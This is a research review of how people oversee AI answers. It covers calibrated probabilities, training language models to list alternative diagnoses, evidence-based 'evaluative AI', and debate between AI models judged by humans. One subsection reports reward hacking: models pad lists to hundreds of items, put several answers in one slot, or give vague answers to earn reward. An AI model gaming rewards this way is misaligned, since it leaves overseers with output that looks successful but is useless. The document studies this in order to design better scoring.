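The experiments described earlier do not settle the question. Probabilities influenced which diagnosis people chose for skin lesions, but a similarity score did not make people more accurate at matching faces. The image-labelling experiment had no group that saw the label without its probability.

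Telling people an AI's overall accuracy may not be enough for them to rely on it appropriately. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as before, they would have done far better by copying it. Explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. The more confident people were before seeing the AI's answer, the less likely they were to adopt it when it conflicted with their own.

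### What a calibrated 70% leaves out

A calibrated probability can help the engineer decide whether to check a diagnosis, though it doesn't identify which diagnoses are wrong. Suppose a wrong diagnosis wastes three hours, and a half-hour check would reveal it. Checking is worthwhile at 70%, where it saves an average of 54 minutes (30% of three hours), but not at 95%, where it saves only nine. However, an engineer who follows this rule will miss every error among the diagnoses given 95%. If there are 60 of these and the AI is calibrated, about three will be wrong.

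The engineer also can't tell from the probability what to check, because the same 70% can have different causes. If a log file is missing, the engineer should try to recover it. If a cache fault would produce the same symptoms as a memory leak, the engineer needs a test that distinguishes the two. If the server runs software that the AI has rarely encountered, the 70% itself may be unreliable, and the engineer should ask someone who knows that software.

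## Can a language model be trained to produce a good list?

Training can teach a language model to list more of the plausible answers, but it sometimes makes the model's first answer less likely to be correct. A badly chosen reward can also produce lists hundreds of items long. Models trained to give one right answer tend to give the same answer each time, so an organisation can't rely on repeating a question to collect alternatives. The studies in this section compared models' lists with answer keys, but did not test whether the lists help a human overseer.

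### Why models repeat one answer

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 55% to a memory leak, 25% to a cache fault and 10% to a failing disk. If it named each cause with those probabilities, its average reward would be 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.10², or about 0.38. If it named the memory leak every time, its average reward would be 0.55. Training therefore pushes the model towards always giving the same answer, even one with a 45% chance of being wrong.

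Puri and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3-8B in this way to diagnose written patient cases. When they sampled 30 answers for each patient, they got only about four different diagnoses on average.

A model that usually gives one answer may still be able to find the others. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six open-weight models puzzles with several valid solutions, and each model strongly favoured one of them. On logic puzzles with six solutions, the three main models gave their rarest solution only 4% to 10% of the time. When added clues ruled out every other solution, the models found the remaining one at least 95% of the time.

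The reward may not be the only reason models favour one solution. One model that Hou and Tang tested already did so before reinforcement learning, and the training made no clear difference. Varying the order of the information in the puzzle, or the order in which the model was told to search, produced a wider range of valid answers on two kinds of puzzle, but shuffling the information did not help with scheduling meetings.

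Asking a second model may not help much either. On one set of puzzles, any two models had the same favourite solution 63% to 91% of the time, compared with about 30% by chance. If this also happens with server failures, then when two models both diagnose a memory leak, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Asking for a list

A model can also give several answers in one reply. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat et al., 2025) tested 15 models on medical exam questions without answer options. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 49.2% of the time when it gave one answer, and 68.5% of its lists, which averaged 3.4 items, contained the right answer. Thirteen of the 15 models did better with lists, as expected, since a list allows more attempts.

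Some models padded their lists. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, averaged 95 items per list, and 483 when prompted to reason first. Many of the extra items were repeats. One of the researchers' own models also began with varied answers and then repeated itself, possibly because it was trained on few lists and had not learned when to stop.

A longer list is not necessarily more likely to have the right answer near the top. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024), which used 75 difficult hospital cases, GPT-3.5 listed an average of 30 diagnoses per case and GPT-4 about 15. GPT-4 had the right diagnosis among its first three in 42% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 24%, though this difference could be due to chance.

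Near-duplicates are harder to detect than exact repeats. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* converts each diagnosis on a five-item list into a standard disease code and measures how similar the diagnoses are. A test like this could show that five apparent alternatives are variations on two.

### Strong final diagnoses, weak early lists

Even recent models have trouble identifying exactly which diagnoses a doctor should consider early on. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. Each case revealed information in stages, with questions about the possible diagnoses, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

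The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about possible diagnoses. They did best on final diagnoses. *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*, a release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reports that every model gave a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information.

The scoring explains part of this gap. Each question could have several right options, and medical students matched the model's written answer to the options. An answer counted as a failure unless it included every right option and no wrong ones. Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will fail 83% of the time, because its chance of getting all eight right is 0.8⁸, or 17%. If a question about the final diagnosis requires just one such judgment, the same model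 will fail 20% of the time.

The gap in raw accuracy was much smaller. A regression estimated that accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on early diagnoses than on final ones. The models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, so their average accuracy on early diagnoses must have been roughly 60% or more. This average and a failure rate above 80% can both be correct only if raw accuracy gives credit for partly correct answers.

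The remaining 21 points probably reflect a real difference in difficulty, since an early question comes before the test results that rule out most of the possibilities. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, a 2023 study by some of the same researchers, scored the proportion of correct responses and also found that ChatGPT did worst on early diagnoses.

The failure rate Rao and colleagues report does not establish their conclusion that language models settle on single answers too soon, because a model fails whether it leaves out one diagnosis or lists one too many. The researchers also ignored the order of the diagnoses, switched off optional reasoning settings and did not test doctors on the same questions. Their results show that the models' lists of diagnoses to consider often differed from the manual's, but they do not show how useful the models' ranked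 lists would be to an overseer.

### Rewarding several answers at once

Puri and colleagues changed the reward to teach the model to write a list. In their method, Multi-Answer RL, the model reasons once and gives a fixed number of different answers, K (three in the main experiments). The basic version of the reward is the number of correct answers. If any answer repeats another, the reward is zero.

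A second version also has the model state its confidence in each answer, and subtracts the average squared error of those confidences from the reward. Damani's team developed this kind of calibration training for single answers, and the second version extends it to lists.

In one example, the model gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. If only pneumonia is right, the average squared error is (0.40² + 0.70² + 0.30²) / 3 = 0.247, so the reward is 1 − 0.247 = 0.753. The table compares this list with a more confident version of it.

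| Confidences | Error if tuberculosis is right | Error if pneumonia is right | Error if none is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.113 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.572 | 0.272 |

The confident list scores better if the diagnosis is tuberculosis and much worse if it is pneumonia. If the true probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, the first list has an average error of 0.22 and the confident one 0.345. As with single answers, the model scores better by stating its real uncertainty.

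In the medical data, however, "right" means that a condition belongs on the list of plausible diagnoses, and several can be right at once. For one patient, a 61-year-old man with a fever and chest pain who was coughing up blood, the trained model gave pulmonary embolism 45%, pneumonia 35% and tuberculosis 20%. The answer key contained nine conditions, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. Training had rewarded the model for predicting whether pneumonia was on the answer key, but a doctor might take the 35% as the chance that the man had pneumonia.

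### What the training gained and lost

The researchers tested the method on medical cases, factual questions with some necessary information missing, and short programming tasks. The table shows results for the plain reward. "One answer" refers to a model trained to give a single answer. The researchers either sampled it three times or asked it for three answers in one reply.

| Task | Model | Right answers per set | Top-1 accuracy | Tokens per set |
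|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cases | One answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| | One answer, asked for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| | Multi-Answer RL | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| Ambiguous questions | One answer, sampled three times | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| | One answer, asked for three | 0.23 | 0.17 | 551 |
| | Multi-Answer RL | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| Programming | One answer, sampled three times | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
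| | One answer, asked for three | 0.95 | 0.35 | 695 |
| | Multi-Answer RL | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

The paper's table describes right answers per set as a count, but the formula divides that count by three, so the comparisons between rows are more reliable than the individual figures.

On the medical cases, right answers per set rose from 0.62 to 0.79, while top-1 accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The plain reward is the same wherever a right answer appears in the list, so it doesn't train the model to put its best answer first. But top-1 accuracy also fell to 0.42 when the researchers asked the single-answer model for three answers, so the list format may be responsible.

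This loss could outweigh the benefit of the extra answers. The overseer in the earlier calculation keeps 95% of right first answers, finds the right answer half the time when it is lower on the list, and finds it 10% of the time when it is missing. With a single answer, they correct 20% of errors. If top-1 accuracy is 50% for both formats, the list does better when the right answer is lower down in more than 12.5% of all cases. If the list's top-1 accuracy is only 42% while the single answer's stays at 50%, that share has to exceed 29.5%.

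On ambiguous questions, the model trained with Multi-Answer RL included the right answer in its list more often than three samples from the single-answer model did, and top-1 accuracy stayed at 0.19.

The programming results are the strongest, but they overstate the method's advantage because the single-answer model used for comparison did poorly. Its top-1 accuracy was 0.29, lower than the 0.34 that the same model achieved before training when asked for three programs. The programs may also differ less than the reported count implies, because the researchers counted programs as different if their code had a different structure. In one example, the model wrote three programs to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of them converted each number to text and compared the lengths, but stored the intermediate results differently.

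Adding confidences to the reward worked well on the medical cases, where the first answer's calibration error was 0.01, compared with 0.16 under the plain reward. The sets contained almost as many right answers, at 0.77 per set. It worked less well on the ambiguous questions, where the first answer's error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer and its confidence.

Puri and colleagues trace the problem to the model's tendency to make its confidences add up to 100%. Fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer, so the total should usually have been far lower. An overseer given such a list would see almost no probability left for answers not on it, even though the right answer was usually missing.

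### Rewarding the order of the list

The order of a list can also be part of the reward. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, with three different rewards:

- **Anywhere on the list:** 1 if the list contains the right answer.
- **Reciprocal rank:** 1 divided by the right answer's position, so first place earns 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1.
- **Reciprocal rank with a judge:** the same, except that another language model decides whether an item means the same as the right answer. The other two rewards compare the wording.

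They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate lists written by a larger model. The table gives average results on four sets of medical questions. A language model judged which answers were right, and a list with no right answer counted as zero in the average reciprocal rank.

| Model and method | Lists with the right answer | Average reciprocal rank | Items per list |
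|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 40.0% | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 48.9% | 0.42 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, anywhere on the list | 56.6% | 0.40 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reciprocal rank | 61.6% | 0.45 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reciprocal rank with a judge | 60.9% | 0.49 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt only | 68.5% | 0.59 | 3.4 |

All the training methods did better than prompting the same model. The reward with a judge gave the best balance between including the right answer and keeping the list short. Its lists contained the right answer almost as often as the 17-item lists and were about a quarter as long. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, did better without this training. An organisation with access to a strong model may therefore gain more from asking it for a list than from training a small model.

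Training a model to write lists could also make it worse at giving one answer. The model trained to imitate lists kept writing them when asked for a single answer, and was right only about 1% of the time on those requests. Training with a judge lowered single-answer accuracy from 43.2% to 30.4%. This loss is avoidable, because when the researchers used a different language model as the judge, accuracy stayed at 43.2% and the lists were almost as good.

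### How a model can game the reward

Like top-k accuracy, a reward for having the right answer anywhere on the list never falls as the list grows. When the researchers trained the newer Qwen3-4B with this reward, the share of its lists that contained the right answer rose from 53.0% to 71.6%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68.5%. But its lists grew to an average of about 800 items, too many for any overseer to use, and its average reciprocal rank barely changed.

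Rewarding rank did not always prevent huge lists. An answer in 100th place still earns 0.01, and three other models trained with reciprocal rank produced lists averaging more than 700 items. Many of those items were probably repeats.

A model can also put several answers in one item. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained one model to give a single answer and rewarded it whenever the right words appeared anywhere in its reply. It learned to put several answers in the space for one. Another model, scored by a simplified judge, received rewards for vague or grouped answers. An AI diagnosing a server could do the same by listing "a software problem", which would often be true but would not help the engineer decide what to check.

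The researchers tried to shorten the lists by reducing the reward for each extra item. At one setting, a list of two kept 70% of its reward, a list of three kept 40%, a list of four kept 10%, and longer lists earned nothing. Four models then averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 items per list, and the share of their lists that contained the right answer fell from 57–66% to 27–34%.

The penalty for extra items was too harsh for the kind of list an engineer might want. If three causes have probabilities of 55%, 25% and 10%, the average reward is 0.55 for listing only the first, 0.56 for the first two (0.7 × 0.80) and 0.36 for all three (0.4 × 0.90). In a separate test, a milder penalty of 10% for each extra item still produced lists averaging only 1.5 items.

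Fixing the number of answers at three, as Puri's team did, keeps lists from growing too long but forces the model to give three answers even when only one is plausible. Another option is to train the model in stages. A model first trained with reinforcement learning to answer multiple-choice questions averaged only about five items per list after list training.

### Scoring a list for an overseer

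A good score should count answers by meaning, so that two names for one disease don't count as two alternatives. It should also allow for more than one acceptable answer. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues checked 1,149 medical questions against experts' lists of valid answers, they found 43 cases where a list was wrong according to the original answer key but contained a valid answer.

The score should depend on the order of the list because people often follow the first item, as the radiologists did. A score that includes probabilities can also reward a model for showing how much more likely its first answer is than the others.

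The best length for a list depends on the overseer's time. Suppose an engineer needs five minutes to check each listed cause, and finding the true cause on the list saves two hours. An extra cause is then worth listing if it has more than about a 4% chance of being right (5 minutes out of 120). The failing disk, at 10%, would stay on the list, but hundreds of obscure faults would be left off. A fixed percentage penalty doesn't take these times into account.

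Scoring the residual, the probability left for answers not on the list, would penalize a model more for an incomplete list. Under Puri's reward, the tuberculosis list has an average error of 0.113 when none of its three answers is right, less than half its error when pneumonia is right. The list also earns no credit for correctness when all three answers are wrong, but its error includes no penalty for leaving no probability for another diagnosis.

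Suppose the score treated "something else" as a fourth answer, to which this list gives a confidence of zero. The list's average error would be 0.335 if all three diagnoses were wrong and 0.185 if pneumonia was right. A list that gave the same diagnoses 30%, 20% and 20%, and "something else" 30%, would have an average error of 0.165 if all three were wrong. Honest confidences already earn the highest average reward without this change, but the results on the ambiguous questions suggest that the incentive was too weak to overcome the model's tendency to make them add up to 100%.

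A list can contain the right answer and still be full of implausible ones. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* argues that researchers should also measure how strongly the case description supports each diagnosis. By that measure, the engineer's list would score better if its second and third causes fit the server's logs than if they were merely other common faults.

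## Is it better to give evidence for and against each alternative than to rank them?

A ranked list can include the right answer without giving the overseer any way to recognise it. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that AI systems stop recommending answers and instead give evidence for and against each possibility. In some experiments, people who worked this way accepted fewer of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its right answers. The format therefore seems to suit an AI that is often wrong better than one that is usually right. When overseers can't judge the evidence themselves, two AI models can argue for rival answers in front of them. Such debates have helped people in some experiments but not in others.

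### Advice without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what the other person is considering and gives evidence for and against it, but never offers an answer. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That vote is weak evidence of which friend would help more, since the radiologists' ratings of the advice they received did not show which format was best either.

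Miller calls Prudence's approach "evaluative AI" and gives two reasons for it:

- **Control.** A system that recommends an answer also decides which answer the person gets help with. An engineer who suspects the cache learns little from an explanation of why the AI chose "memory leak".
- **How people decide.** People who face a puzzling event usually think of possible causes and then look for evidence about each. A recommendation gives them a different task, which is to work out whether the AI's reasoning is sound.

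Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly chose an answer and then looked for evidence against it. This supports giving people evidence against the answer they favour more than it supports treating all the options evenly.

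In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven diagnoses to three without indicating which is most likely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and recent change in colour count against it. The doctor can then look at the other diagnoses in the same way.

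A ranked list with reasons may not give evidence both for and against each alternative. The list GPT-4 gave the radiologists had reasons for its first diagnosis and against the other four. Miller also suspects that probabilities could make people fixate on the most likely option, much as a recommendation does.

He intends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to think about. He also accepts that it will probably take more mental effort, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

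### How strongly a finding counts

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system of this kind around a measure called weight of evidence. It compares how likely a finding is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if one of the rival hypotheses is true:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding under the hypothesis / probability of the finding under its rivals)

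A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means that the finding makes no difference.

Suppose memory use climbs steadily before 80% of server failures caused by memory leaks and 20% of other failures. The ratio is 4, so a steady climb has a weight of about +1.39 for a memory leak. Suppose the server also failed minutes after someone changed the cache settings, which is true of 5% of failures caused by memory leaks and 20% of other failures. The ratio is 0.25, so the weight is about −1.39. An engineer who started at a 50% probability of a memory leak should go up to 80% after the first finding and back to 50% after the second.

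A ranked list would show only the final 50%. The evidence shows that two strong clues conflict, so the engineer knows to look more closely at the memory readings and the cache change.

Adding up the weights this way is valid only if the findings are independent of each other once the cause is known, as Le's system assumes. If two findings are readings of the same symptom, adding their weights counts the same evidence twice.

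The weights also leave out how common each cause is. Suppose memory leaks are ten times as common as failing disks, and a finding is four times as likely with a failing disk as with a memory leak. After that finding, a leak is still 2.5 times as likely as a failing disk. An engineer who saw only the evidence might choose the disk, but a calibrated ranked list would put the leak first.

### Two experiments with house prices

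Le and colleagues asked 302 people in the United States, Britain and Australia to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location, and one of three displays. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

| What people saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | Brier score |
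|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence about all three prices, with no answer | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

Compared with a recommendation, evidence about all three prices reduced over-reliance by about 21 points and raised under-reliance by about seven. It also helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. People who saw the evidence chose the AI's answer 22 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, while the difference was eight points for people who saw a recommendation. The three groups took about the same time.

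The Brier score improved only slightly, and all three groups scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every answer they chose a 50% chance of being right. Some of the apparent over-reliance in the groups that saw no recommendation may be coincidence.

The result depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the percentages in the table stayed the same for a more accurate AI, and everyone who avoided one of its errors found the right price. Evidence about all three prices would then lead to more right answers than a recommendation only if the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. If only half of the avoided errors became right answers, that threshold would be about 61%.

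In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their choices. People who saw evidence about all three prices mentioned that evidence more than the other groups did, and some noticed when it supported two prices about equally. But evidence can mislead people, just as a recommendation can. For one expensive house, the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw evidence about all three prices chose medium.

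### An experiment that found no benefit

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each person, such as age, education and whether they worked part-time. The evidence consisted of charts and short texts showing which facts raised or lowered the AI's estimate.

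| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| The AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| The probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The last row shows the version closest to Miller's proposal, because people chose when to see the evidence. It had the worst average score, although the differences between the five scores were not statistically significant. Of the 91 people in that group, 57 opened the evidence for all four estimates. They usually opened both sides within a few seconds, which suggests that they were not using the evidence to test an idea of their own.

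Several differences could explain why Le's participants benefited and Kornowicz's did not:

- **The AI's accuracy.** Kornowicz's AI was right about 15 of the 20 people in the experiment, or 75%. That is almost exactly the threshold calculated from Le's results, at which evidence and recommendations would do equally well.
- **The number of options.** With only two options, evidence against one is evidence for the other. An ordinary explanation of the AI's estimate therefore contains most of the same information. With three prices, people could learn something from each set of evidence.
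- **Access to the evidence.** Le's participants saw some evidence by default. In Kornowicz's closest version of the proposal, people had to click for it.
- **The comparison.** Le's experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the evidence was better than no help. Kornowicz's recommendation was a probability, which already tells people how doubtful the AI's answer is.

Each person in Kornowicz's experiment made only four estimates, so it could also have missed a modest benefit.

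### Strong and weak AI

One experiment varied the AI's accuracy directly. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People could do this correctly about 80% of the time without help. The researchers told each participant that the AI was right either 90% or 65% of the time, which was true. After a first guess, participants received help from an AI in one of three roles:

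- **Recommender:** the AI's answer, with the words in the text that counted for and against it.
- **Analyser:** words for and against each of the three categories, with the two likeliest categories highlighted but no recommendation.
- **Devil's advocate:** words that counted against the participant's own guess, and one alternative to consider, even when the AI agreed with the guess.

People were most accurate with the 90% AI when it recommended an answer, and with the 65% AI when it acted as an analyser, though the analyser's lead over the recommender could be due to chance. The analyser did clearly reduce over-reliance on the 65% AI. The calculation from Le's results would predict this pattern.

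The devil's advocate helped people avoid some errors but also made them doubt correct answers. Participants did not want to keep using it, regardless of the AI's accuracy. Ma and colleagues suggest that an AI could recommend an answer when its confidence is high and analyse the options when it is low. This would require calibrated probabilities, and it would still not warn an overseer when the AI is confident but wrong.

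None of these experiments compared evidence with a list of alternatives and their probabilities. *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) came closest. It asked 275 people to predict which of three ports a ship was heading for and to decide whether the coast guard should intervene. Participants saw the AI's probabilities with an explanation, a single answer with an explanation, or evidence for and against each possibility. The AI was right in three of the six scenarios.

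People had clearly better Brier scores with evidence than with probabilities in three of the 12 comparisons (two decisions in each of six scenarios), and clearly worse scores in none. They also took about 15% longer with probabilities. Whether they did better with evidence or with a single answer depended on the scenario. When predicting the port, they did better with the single answer in three scenarios, including the two simplest, and with the evidence in the other three.

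People given evidence made fewer errors in predicting the ship's destination when the AI was wrong, but more when it was right. Because the AI was wrong half the time, the test again favoured a format that makes people less likely to follow it. Alshehri's results therefore suggest that evidence can work about as well as probabilities on hard cases, but not that it would if the AI were accurate.

### Does a recommendation change how much evidence people require?

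Two formats can produce the same accuracy but different kinds of error. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. The AI's advice was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same with recommendations, with evidence alone and with no AI, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to answer that a theme was present. Those who saw only evidence needed about as much as those who worked alone.

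Letting people explore other interpretations did not prevent this shift if they also saw a recommendation. People who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes, but they required the same amount of evidence as people who knew less.

Requiring less evidence is not always worse, although Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendations made them somewhat less so. The same shift could lead to more false accusations in a search for criminal suspects, but fewer missed cases in a search for dangerous diseases. People also took longer with evidence alone, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 with a plain recommendation.

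Specialists who have little time may benefit from a recommendation. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 American clinicians on simulated cases of badly injured children. The clinicians had to decide quickly whether to give each child a blood transfusion and whether to call for brain surgery. A simulated AI summarised the patient's condition as information came in, and in some cases also gave a recommendation at the end.

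The summary alone did not clearly improve decisions compared with no AI. The summary plus a recommendation raised the odds of a correct decision to 1.8 times those without AI, but the difference between the two kinds of help could be due to chance. The summary did not set out evidence for and against each treatment, so this was only a partial test of Miller's idea.

Most clinicians had made up their minds before they saw the recommendations, and were rarely misled by them. After a correct recommendation, they switched from a wrong decision to the right one 15 times, but kept a wrong decision 51 times. After an incorrect recommendation, they switched from a right decision to a wrong one only twice. For these specialists, ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice, and removing the recommendation would not have solved it.

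### A method from intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts have a similar method that does not need a computer, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which CIA veteran Richards Heuer described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well does not help the analyst choose between them, like a finding with a weight of zero. The analyst tries to disprove the hypotheses and favours the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

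Controlled tests have found limited support for the method. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on the same problem. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The study found mixed evidence that the method made them less likely to favour information that fitted their existing view, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

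An AI could fill in the table, so that nobody skipped a step. But the analyst would then have to check the AI's marks, and a table with five hypotheses and 20 pieces of evidence has 100 of them.

### Debate between two AIs

Evidence helps only if the overseer can judge it. An engineer can check whether memory use climbed, but most people can't tell whether a rule of contract law applies to a particular case. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 for such situations. Two equally capable models argue for rival answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The proposal relies on the idea that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

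*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) was an early test of whether arguments for competing answers help people choose between them. Participants answered questions about long passages that they had not read in full. People who knew the passage had written one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Seeing both arguments did not make readers more accurate, and a follow-up that added a second round of arguments also found no benefit.

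*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found a large benefit from debate. Language models debated questions about passages that they could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The judges could see which of the debaters' quotations from the passage were genuine, which gave them something reliable to check. The two experiments also differed in who wrote the arguments and how long the debates were, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

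Hiding the passage from the judge gives debate an advantage it may not have elsewhere. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that debate does not consistently beat answering directly when the judge has the same information as the debaters.

Two newer experiments tested people on factual claims without a hidden passage and compared debate with a single AI advocate that argued for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used statements about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules.

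| Experiment | What judges saw | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Single advocate | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Scientific developments | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Scientific developments | Single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, while a single advocate did not. But Carro's judges may have improved partly because their initial accuracy was unusually low. Their percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that small, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

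In Carro's experiment, more confident judges were right more often. In a larger pool of judges who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100. When several judges' answers were combined in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

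Debate worked less reliably when weaker AI models replaced human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate may also become less effective as the gap in ability between judge and debaters widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate did best of the methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

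### When the AI is usually right

The single advocate in these experiments doesn't represent an ordinary AI answer well. Carro's team assigned it the wrong answer in half of the sessions, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports the same split in earlier experiments. Someone who always trusted such an advocate would be right half the time, while someone who always trusted an AI that is right 90% of the time would do far better than any of the judges in the table.

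Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a more realistic case. They gave 192 people four questions each, on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read arguments that a language model had written for both possible answers.

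People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the AI got wrong. But their Brier score was worse (0.376 compared with 0.329), so their probabilities were less accurate overall.

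The reported figures also show that people did worse than the AI because they discarded more of its right answers than they corrected wrong ones. Across both groups, they ended with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's direct answer was wrong. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must also have ended with the wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right. They corrected more than a third of the wrong answers and discarded only about 18% of the right ones, but there were three times as many right ones. In 20 of the 72 corrected cases, GPT-3.5 itself had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so people deserve less credit for those.

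### When nobody argues for the right answer

In all these debate experiments, one of the two answers was right. An AI that chooses which two answers to argue for can't guarantee that either is right. If neither is, a judge who has to pick one will always be wrong. If this happened in 20% of cases and the judge were as accurate as Khan's human judges in the rest, overall accuracy would be about 70%.

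A debate between two wrong answers might still help the judge notice that something is missing, because each side benefits from exposing the other's real flaws. But neither side benefits from mentioning a third answer, so the judge would have to find it alone. At a minimum, the judge needs to be able to answer "neither". The experiments described here do not show how often people would use that option correctly, but the doctors noticed only 36 of 100 missing diagnoses, which suggests that many people would not.

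Weight of evidence has the same weakness, because it compares each hypothesis only with its listed rivals. Suppose a server responds slowly in 60% of memory leaks, 20% of cache faults and 90% of network faults. If the list contains only the leak and the cache fault, and they start out equally likely, slow responses raise the probability of a leak from 50% to 75%. If the list also includes the network fault, and all three start out equally likely, the same slow responses give the leak a probability of 35% and the network fault 53%. The evidence about the leak is accurate in both cases, but the shorter list makes the case for a leak look much stronger.

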